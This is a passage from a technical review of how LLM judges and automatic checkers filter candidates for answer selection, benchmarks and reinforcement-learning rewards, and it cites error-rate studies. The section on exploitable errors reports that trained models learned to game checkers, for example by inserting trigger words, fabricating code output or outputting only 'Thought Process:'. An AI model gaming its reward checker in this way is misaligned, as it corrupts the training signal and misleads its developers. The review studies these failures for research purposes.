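| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model judges its own answers with the form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges with the form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b reasons freely and picks | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one of the four answers is right | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The form made the judge stricter as the problems got harder. T fell from 87% on GSM8K to 61% on MATH-500 and 25% on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, while F never exceeded 5.2%. In 138 JEEBench cases, the majority answer was wrong but another answer was right. The judge passed no answers in 109 of these cases, so the wrong majority answer stood.

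The judge that reasoned freely could decline to choose, and it did so on 68% of the JEEBench cases where the answers differed. A correct answer was available in only 6% of those cases, so the judge was nearly always right to decline, but the system then returned the majority answer, which was nearly always wrong. A system that can tell the user it has no reliable answer should do so when the judge declines.

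The small models did harm when they judged their own work because their verdicts were not reliable enough to justify overriding the vote. On the GSM8K problems that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time. An accepting verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is good by T/F, so T/F must exceed about 32 to justify replacing a three-vote answer with a one-vote answer. On GSM8K, T/F was 1.6 for the small models and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

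Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to vet by solving them, but it also did better than the majority vote on the original problems. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b could answer the original problems itself. Since it is many times larger than the models it was judging, having it answer them directly might have been the better use of it.

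### More attempts call for a stricter filter

Iyengar found the same pattern as in the first table using data from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. An agent had attempted each of 492 issues at least 22 times, and a language model had estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Iyengar considered probability thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as well as no filter, and counted an issue as unresolved if every patch failed the filter.

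With one attempt per issue, filtering patches at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. A single attempt succeeds only if the patch is correct and the filter accepts it, so the filter must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches, with no second attempt to replace them.

Iyengar then built a planner that estimates p, T and F from a small labelled sample and chooses the threshold with the highest predicted success. It used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On issues outside the labelled sample, its choices fell short of the best available threshold by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Always using a threshold of 0.5 fell short by 2.6 points, and never filtering fell short by 3.6.

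The planner has to allow for differences between issues. This judge was more lenient on easy issues, and a simpler planner that used one T for all issues chose the strictest threshold at 16 attempts. That threshold was too strict, and the simpler planner's average loss rose to 2.4 points, hardly better than always using a threshold of 0.5.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

A random accepted candidate is no better than the first accepted one, so a system that chooses at random can stop as soon as a candidate passes. The average number of attempts is then 1/s, as Dorner and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues both show. In the example, the average is 3.2 attempts with the lenient filter and 6.1 with the strict one.

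If the system keeps trying candidates until one passes the filter, its success rate reaches the ceiling. With the strict filter, that is 91% after an average of 6.1 attempts, compared with 86% for a fixed batch of 16. The fixed batch includes unnecessary attempts when an early candidate passes, and sometimes none of the 16 passes.

Sequential attempts take longer than parallel ones, and some problems need a limit on the number of attempts. If the generator can never solve a problem, the strict filter still accepts an answer after 50 attempts on average, and that answer is always wrong. In tests on whole datasets, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 attempts.

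Iyengar simulated early stopping on programming-contest problems, with the contest's public tests as the filter. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as making a fixed number of attempts and used 5–25% less of the budget. Using the leftover budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because no generator could solve most of the problems.

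### Why early gains do not predict later ones

If accuracy rises when a developer tests a system with a few attempts per problem, it may not keep rising with more attempts and a stricter threshold. Dorner and colleagues explain that light and heavy filtering use different ends of the judge's ROC curve, and the curve's shape at one end is a poor guide to its shape at the other. Light filtering uses the lenient end, near the top right corner, where the judge rejects only the worst candidates. Heavy filtering uses the strict end, near the origin, where the judge accepts only a few candidates with very high scores.

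In this example, p is again 0.3, and two judges have the same T and F at a lenient threshold but different rates at a strict one.

| Judge and threshold | T | F | Precision | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, lenient | 95% | 40% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Judge 1, strict | 20% | 2% | 81% | 14 |
| Judge 2, strict | 20% | 0.2% | 98% | 16 |

No test at the lenient threshold could distinguish these two judges. At the strict threshold, the first returns a wrong answer about 19% of the time and the second about 2%.

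The slope of the ROC curve at the origin determines how far accuracy can rise. Call it m. It is the value that T/F approaches as the threshold becomes extremely strict, and the limit on accuracy is

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.3, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 81%, and a slope of 100 gives 98%. If the slope is 1, the highest scores contain no information and accuracy falls to 30%. The limit is 100% only if the slope is infinite, as it is when some good candidates score higher than every bad one.

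Dorner and colleagues prove that the same limit applies whether the system tightens its threshold and resamples or generates more candidates and returns the one with the highest score. They also prove that results from a limited number of attempts are usually compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy. This is true even if the ROC curve has the usual shape, with a slope that never increases from left to right. If the curve can have any shape, the same results are also compatible with accuracy that eventually falls to zero.

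Their experiments showed the effect on GSM8K, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers. Two judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but a clear gap appeared as the number of attempts grew.

Measuring judges directly at strict thresholds takes many labels. Among 100 bad candidates, the first judge in the table would accept about 2 and the second probably none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 bad candidates, the first would be expected to accept 20 and the second 2.

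### When a wrong answer does harm

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Under that assumption, an extra attempt never lowers the expected success of a system that picks at random from the accepted candidates. But if wrong answers do harm, extra attempts can make the system worse.

Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that weak models cannot always match strong ones by trying until something passes, as many researchers then hoped. They filtered programs with the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used much larger test suites as the ground truth. Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

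They then scored each correct program as 1, gave each false acceptance a penalty, and counted both computation and returning nothing as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With larger penalties, it could be best not to use the model at all.

This is because later attempts are mostly at hard problems. The generator solves easy problems in the first few attempts, so a problem is probably hard if several programs for it have already been rejected. On hard problems, a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong.

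Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, and each attempt at them succeeds 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and each attempt succeeds 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following chances.

| First accepted program arrives on | Chance the problem is easy, before this attempt | Chance the accepted program is good |
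|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 58% | 84% |
| Attempt 2 | 17% | 58% |
| Attempt 3 | 3% | 42% |
| Attempt 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because a program accepted on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one attempt. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it should not try at all.

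The best limit on attempts varied between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, false acceptances became much more common with more attempts. For the Code Llama models the increase was gradual, so more attempts were worthwhile, especially when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Newer models solve nearly all such short programming problems, but the same reasoning applies to any mix of easy and hard problems.

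*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same trend in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and more of them were wrong on problems that had taken more attempts to get an accepted answer. Language models given the same task underestimated the error rate. A system can use the number of attempts before an acceptance as a warning sign, for example by sending late acceptances to a person to check.

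### Stronger generators and fixed tests

Two findings about generator strength seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted programs is wrong. But Iyengar's HumanEval results show that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. F, the share of wrong programs that pass, was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and F was 0.97 across 17 models, and it was nearly as high across 10 models on MBPP.

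Both can be true because the percentages have different denominators. F is a share of the wrong programs, and stronger models write few of those. Suppose Vicuna-7B gets 10% of its programs right, GPT-4o gets 85% right, and the tests accept every correct program.

| Per 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 | 46.5 |
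| Wrong share of the accepted | 12% | 5% |

The strong model's F is about 20 times the weak model's, but its accepted programs are wrong less than half as often. Its F would have to reach about 77% for its accepted programs to be wrong as often as the weak model's.

The last row matters to people who use the accepted programs, and F to people who maintain the tests. F shows that tests good enough for an older model miss many of the newer model's mistakes. Fixed tests have no threshold to re-tune, so the maintainers have to write better ones.

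Filtering helps weak generators more because F is lower for them. Zhou and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B with the larger Gemma 2 27B, using 64 answers from each per problem and GPT-4o as the judge. Filtering closed 76% of the gap between the two models' success rates. A filter can therefore bring a weaker model close to a moderately stronger one, but Stroebl and colleagues show that it may not be enough when the gap is large.

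### Taking the highest score

If the judge gives scores, the system can return the highest-scoring candidate instead of choosing at random among those above a threshold. Suppose the same judge rates every candidate high, medium or low, and the lenient and strict filters from the first table are two thresholds on those ratings. With p = 0.3, the ratings are as follows.

| Rating | Share of good candidates | Share of bad candidates | Chance that a candidate with this rating is good |
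|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 91% |
| Medium | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| Low | 20% | 90% | 9% |

A system that returns the highest-rated candidate, breaking ties at random, succeeds 30% of the time with one candidate, 65% with four and 90% with 16. With four or 16 candidates, it does better than either threshold, even if the threshold system returns a random rejected candidate when none pass. With one candidate, it does equally well as either threshold with that fallback, because both systems return the only candidate. It behaves like the strict filter when a candidate earns a high rating, and accepts a medium rating when none does. It needs no threshold and always returns a candidate.

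This method's weakness is that it relies on the judge being right about the candidates it scores highest. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the method's accuracy approaches the share of good candidates at the very top of the scale, while the accuracy of random choice approaches the share among all candidates above the threshold. The share at the top is usually higher, but a few bad candidates with very high scores can reverse this.

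Suppose that 1% of the bad candidates in the example, or 0.7% of the pool, outscore every good one. A batch of 16 has an 11% chance of containing at least one of these, and a batch of 500 has a 97% chance. Whenever one is present, the system returns a wrong answer, so generating more candidates eventually makes the results worse. Random choice among the accepted candidates would seldom pick one of them, because they would be a small minority. Dorner and colleagues prove that this decline cannot happen if the slope of the ROC curve never increases from left to right. In this example the slope does increase, because the highest scores all belong to bad candidates.

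Results on real tasks are mixed. On the SWE-Bench issues, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring patch gave a correct one more often than choosing at random among the patches that passed the best of the three thresholds. The difference was 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16. With one attempt, the gap arises entirely because choosing the highest score always returns the only candidate, while a threshold may reject it and return nothing. This may also explain some of the gap at 16 attempts.

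On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weaker judges and scoring models, gave 86–93% accuracy. Choosing at random among answers that a language model judge had accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a single call to a judge did better than the highest Weaver score, with 46–49% accuracy compared with about 43%. A developer can test both methods on the same labelled sample to see which suits a task.

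Dorner and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the SWE-Bench result because they compare different procedures. They show that if the ROC curve has the usual shape, resampling until a candidate passes a threshold is at least as accurate as taking the highest-scoring candidate. This comparison gives both procedures the same average number of attempts. With a perfect judge and p = 0.3, resampling finds a good answer every time and takes 3.3 attempts on average. Taking the best of three succeeds 66% of the time, and taking the best of four succeeds 76% of the time.

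The advantage comes from stopping early on some problems and making more attempts on others. It disappears at large numbers of attempts, where both methods approach the same limit. A system that has to generate a fixed batch in parallel can't gain this advantage, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate will often be better.

### Limiting the judge to candidates that pass a cheap check

A check that takes little compute and works differently from the judge can remove some persuasive mistakes before the judge ranks the remaining candidates. It might run a program's tests, recalculate a sum or look for a quoted fact in the source. Suppose such a check passes 95% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. Combined with the lenient filter, it gives T = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and F = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The ceiling rises from 77% to 92%, and success with 16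 attempts rises from 77% to 91%. With one attempt, success falls slightly, from 24% to 23%.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a rule of this kind. The judge was a small model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, and each question had four candidate answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer has to be found by combining several documents. The cheap check was whether an answer appeared word for word in those documents. The rule works in this order:

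1. Return the most common answer by default.
2. If that answer fails the check and the judge's favourite passes, return the judge's favourite.
3. If both fail, ask the model to work out a new answer, and return it if it passes.

| Method | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 separate questions | GSM8K, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 15.3% | 13.3% | 55.4% |
| Most common answer | 15.3% | 20.0% | 55.8% |
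| Judge's favourite | 15.7% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Rule with the check | 17.3% | 26.7% | 58.2% |

On the 300 questions, letting the judge choose freely was barely more accurate than taking the most common answer. After fixing the rule, Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods once on 30 separate questions. The judge's free choices were right on 3, the most common answer on 6, and the rule's choices on 8. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 of the 30 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but this sample is too small to show how often it would make that mistake in general.

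Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting what the judge may overrule, but their rule can also return a new answer that wasn't among the four candidates. It did so in 4 of the 8 cases where it departed from the most common answer. On GSM8K, the rule doesn't use the judge's choice. It returns a newly calculated answer if that answer passes a consistency check, and the most common answer otherwise. The GSM8K gain is therefore evidence for solving the problem again with a check. A cleaner test would remove the new answers and compare the judge's free choice with its choice among candidates that pass the check.

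The word-for-word check also makes both kinds of error. It rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents, and it accepts wrong names or dates that happen to appear in them. Under this rule, rejecting a correct paraphrase does no harm if it is already the most common answer and neither the judge's favourite nor the new answer passes the check. But if the correct answer is a paraphrase and the judge prefers a wrong answer that appears in the documents, the rule returns the wrong answer.

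## Filtering data for training and benchmarks

When a developer trains a model on the candidates a judge accepts, or builds a benchmark from them, every accepted candidate is used, unlike in a system that shows the user only one answer. A false acceptance therefore trains the model on a flawed example or puts a flawed question in the benchmark. A false rejection makes the set smaller. Generating more candidates restores its size but not always its variety, because a judge tends to reject the same kinds of good candidates each time, such as difficult, unusual or differently worded ones.

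### How a threshold changes the mix

Suppose a pool has 500 bad candidates and 500 good ones, and 100 of the good ones are written in an unusual style. As in the earlier examples, scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is −1 for bad candidates and 1 for good ones in the common style, but only 0 for good ones in the unusual style.

| Threshold | Good, common style | Good, unusual style | Bad | Precision | Unusual share of the good |
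|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 100 | 500 | 50% | 20% |
| 0 | 337 | 50 | 79 | 83% | 13% |
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 11 | 95% | 7% |

A developer who looked only at precision would prefer the threshold of 1, even though it removes 84% of the good candidates in the unusual style. A separate threshold of −1 for the unusual style would keep 84% of its good candidates, but also half of its bad ones. The judge is worse at telling good candidates from bad ones in this style, so no threshold can give the unusual style the same T and F that the common style has at 0.

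Difficulty can have the same effect as style. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The result is cited in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. A benchmark filtered this way would lose about half of its hardest items with correct answers and almost none of its easiest.

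Language is another possible cause. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) measures how much a checker's error rates vary between languages. Overall error rates can hide this variation. For example, a checker that makes only false rejections has an overall error rate of 8% if it rejects 10% of the right answers in a language where 80% of answers are right, and the same rate if it rejects 40% of the right answers in a language where 20% are right. A developer therefore needs to compare false-rejection rates across groups, using labelled samples of the rejected candidates.

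The size of the kept set also matters. A strict threshold on a large text collection may leave so little text that training uses the same documents several times. Precision doesn't show when this repetition starts to do harm. A more direct test is to train a small model on the text kept at each threshold, using the same amount of computation for each, and compare the models on separate tasks.

### A deliberately strict filter for a benchmark

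RARE, Cho and Lee's system for generating questions to test document search, filters its material twice. GPT-5 Nano first removes facts that are incomplete, trivial or only about a document's structure. Later it removes questions that fail any of five checks, for example because they are ambiguous or give away the answer. Eight researchers rechecked 480 of these decisions, half from each stage.

| Stage | Valid items discarded | Flawed items kept |
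|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51 of 163 (31%) | 8 of 77 (10%) |
| Questions | 59 of 167 (35%) | 12 of 73 (16%) |

The paper treats "fail" as the positive class, so discarded valid items count as false positives. Small error rates add up across checks, as they do when plans are judged step by step. If the five checks make independent errors and each wrongly fails about 8% of valid questions, the filter loses 35% of them.

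These percentages apply to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. If the question filter accepts 80% of candidates in normal use, the labels imply that it discards 12% of valid questions and keeps 44% of flawed ones. If it accepts 20%, it discards 69% of valid questions and keeps 5% of flawed ones.

About 10% of the questions the filter kept were flawed, and 49% of those it discarded were valid. Neither figure depends on how much the filter accepts. Cho and Lee report false acceptances as 4.2% of all items checked, including the rejected ones. The 10% figure is more relevant to users of the benchmark, although a later ranking step may remove some of the flawed questions.

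RARE writes several versions of each question, so it can often replace a discarded one. A strict filter does more harm if the questions it discards differ from those it keeps, for instance if it discards questions that combine four facts more often than questions about one.

### How verdicts become rewards

Developers also use filters while a model is learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems and an automatic checker decides which attempts to reward. The checker can be a set of software tests, a program that compares answers with a reference, or a language model. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

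1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them are right. The table shows the results of step 3.

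| Checker's verdicts | First right answer | Second right answer | One wrong answer | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rejects the second right answer | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

A false rejection makes the model less likely to give a right answer in future, and if the checker rejects every right answer to a question, the model learns nothing from that question. A false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as a right one.

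### Recovering false rejections with TinyV

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference often reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A widely used checker, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 of the answers, but two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct. People reviewed 200 of the answers both models had called correct and found that the models had misjudged one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was that an answer or its reference contained words, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

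The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not the false-rejection rate. The model wrote about a million answers, so if nearly all the others were correct and accepted, the false-rejection rate was about 10%.

The errors still removed much of the learning signal on hard questions. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no right answer for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the model being trained had produced a right answer but learned nothing from it.

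TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, which adds about 6% to the cost of training. Xu and colleagues used TinyV to train two models on 5,000 questions where false rejections had occurred. They compared it with Prime Verifier alone, on these questions and on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers. The table shows accuracy on a test with hard-to-check answers and average accuracy over four tests, including that one.

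| Training questions and checker | Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-check test | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-check test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked, Prime Verifier | 53.0% | 49.2% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| Hard to check, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 57.2% |
| Hard to check, with TinyV | 68.7% | 54.5% | 69.1% | 60.0% |

TinyV helped most on the test with hard-to-check answers. On the other three tests, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. The gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of training questions, because Xu and colleagues chose questions with known false rejections.

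Leaving out questions that the checker handles badly also seems to hurt the trained model. Models trained on easily checked questions scored 6 to 7 points lower on the hard-to-check test than models trained on hard-to-check questions with the same checker. But half of that test came from the same collection as the hard-to-check training questions, which may explain part of the difference.

TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't lower F and may raise it. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

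### Which error does more harm?

On average, a good answer earns a reward of T and a bad one earns F, so the strength of the learning signal depends on T − F. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which accuracy rises if T is greater than F, stays the same if they are equal and falls if T is smaller. When T is greater than F in this model, the checker's errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy.

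Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems while randomly flipping some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| T | F | T − F | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
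| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When T − F was 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite for two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where false rejections lowered accuracy faster than false acceptances did. Generating more answers per question didn't close the gap, which conflicts with the prediction that noise only slows learning.

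The two results may differ because of how often the models were right. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the average difference between good and bad answers after step 3 is

(T − F) / √[A(1 − A)]

where A is the share of answers that the checker accepts. If 13% of answers are right, this is about 1.5 for the checker with T = 30% and F = 0, and 0.7 for the one with T = 100% and F = 70%. If 87% are right, the two values swap. False acceptances therefore weaken the signal more when fewer than half of the answers are right, and false rejections weaken it more when over half are right. The formula assumes large groups, and with eight answers the difference is smaller. School mathematics is probably easier for these models than the Python problems, but testing this explanation would require the same experiment at several levels of difficulty.

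Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates, but explain that their design can't show which error is worse. For each group of answers, they randomly decided whether to reject all the right ones and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore has no effect.

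The paper's main experiment shows that the pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. Reversing the verdicts for a whole group 20% of the time lowered the average test score by less than 1 point, although the 95% interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. Reversing them for individual answers only 10% of the time lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used them. In one of those studies, even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Improvement under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were informative.

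### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

Real checkers often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a particular feature, and a model can learn to cause these mistakes, unlike random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into an exact checker for decimal arithmetic.

| Built-in mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower, but a similar final result |
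| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls to almost zero |

The model learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected, and could then improve as usual. But it also learned to trigger the checker's false acceptances. When the checker accepted near misses, F rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, so nearly every answer received a reward and the rewards provided little signal for improvement.

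The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The model mostly added "Certainly" to correct reasoning, but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output. Accuracy could collapse even when F was very low at the start of training, so measuring F on the untrained model may not reveal the risk of collapse.

Language model judges can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to accept phrases commonly used to begin an explanation. After a model was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues trained one model with a 4-billion-parameter judge and another with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of good answers, but the best test score was 0.704 with the smaller judge and 0.871 with the larger one. With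 the smaller judge, rewards kept rising while the test score fell.

Repeated false acceptances don't always do this much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests that always accept certain wrong programs. They reported that the tests inflated rewards during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, and that the errors did not become more common. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger ones might find more ways to exploit the tests.

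Even a perfect check of the final answer can reward bad reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies solutions in which a model makes no real progress and then suddenly writes the right answer. Memorisation is a likely cause, so rewarding these solutions teaches the model to recall answers. When the model had to answer the same problems without any reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solutions.

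Mang and colleagues replaced this check with a judge that scores the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. With this change, the share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that the model could solve with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Sudden unexplained answers became 71% less common.

A judge that accepts many wrong outputs can still be useful if its rejections are reliable. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, but nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong. The paper's method therefore uses only the rejections for training.

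### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows T and F can correct for random errors during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first changes the rewards so that their average is right. If r is the checker's reward of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

(r − F) / (T − F)

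With T = 0.70 and F = 0.05, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.46 and a rejected one gets −0.08. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But as T and F get closer, the corrected rewards become larger and noisier. The correction has to come after step 3 of GRPO, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

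The second method adjusts the training update and needs only the false-rejection rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that when a simulated checker wrongly rejected certain formats, this method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the error rates first and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

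These methods assume that all good answers are equally likely to be rejected and all bad answers are equally likely to be accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the model's own wrong answers served as the reference answers. The second method failed in that experiment even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the reference answers helped. Neither Cai and colleagues' method nor *Noise-corrected GRPO* has been tested with false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger.

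## Reducing false rejections

A filter may reject good candidates because its threshold is too high, its instructions are too demanding, the judge lacks information, or the judge can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones. Lowering the threshold recovers some good candidates but also lets in more bad ones, because it only moves the filter along its ROC curve. Fixing the other problems changes the judge's information or how it decides, so it can produce a better curve.

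### Finding the cause

To find out why the judge makes false rejections, a developer can read about 50 good candidates that an audit found among the rejected ones, along with the judge's reasons, and sort those reasons into groups.

Some apparent false rejections come from wrong labels or missing verdicts rather than the judge's standards. Farrag found 79 programs that had been mislabeled as correct. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on student programs, but could not use 9.7% of the verdicts because of faulty formatting. Their majority rule required eight "valid" votes to accept a comment, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote to reject. Repairing the formatting reduced the largest error in their estimates of each generator's share of valid comments from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

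Other rejections contradict the model's own explanation. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen found 61 reviews by GPT-4o in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected a program while arguing that it was correct. A second call that compares each verdict with its explanation can find such cases with little extra compute.

The remaining reasons usually suggest a repair.

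| What the wrong rejections have in common | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | threshold | lower it, if the costs allow |
| Complaints about things the task doesn't require | rubric | remove or clarify those requirements |
| Complaints that something can't be confirmed | missing context | supply the information |
| Unusual but valid methods or formats | rubric or ability | add valid alternatives to the tests |
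| Specific faults that don't exist | ability | demand evidence, or use a better judge |

The written reasons for rejections are only clues to the cause, so the developer should also count false rejections by task. Yin and colleagues found that most false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task, and changing the threshold would not help in those cases.

When a judge makes one kind of error much more often than the other, adjusting its acceptance threshold is a reasonable first step. Gupta and Joshi cite a scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That threshold could be right if false acceptances are very harmful, but otherwise a lower one would probably be better. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, though, so the model might accept natural mistakes more often.

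### Supplying missing context

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference it can make to leave restaurant names out of the reviews a judge sees. Five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. The user had set several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and the recommendation either met them all or broke one. The judges saw the options and excerpts from customer reviews, which named the restaurant in one condition but not in the other.

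The researchers also varied what the assistant said about its own work. Some recommendations came with no account of the work, and others came with a detailed claim that the assistant had checked every requirement. The table shows how often three of the judges rejected a correct recommendation.

| Judge | Unnamed reviews, no account | Unnamed reviews, fullest account | Named reviews, no account | Named reviews, fullest account |
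|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Naming the restaurants reduced false rejections for all five judges. The longer accounts made the three judges in the table stricter but had much less effect on two Claude Opus models. On average, the judges caught over 99% of the wrong recommendations with every type of account. But the review that exposed the error was always in view, so this result doesn't show how well they would find a hidden error.

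Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons for all 934 false rejections. When the judge wasn't given restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons were that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When it was given names, none of the reasons were of this kind, and the overall false-rejection rate fell from about 52% to 30%. In about half of the remaining cases, the judge had rejected the recommendation because no review confirmed that it met some requirement.

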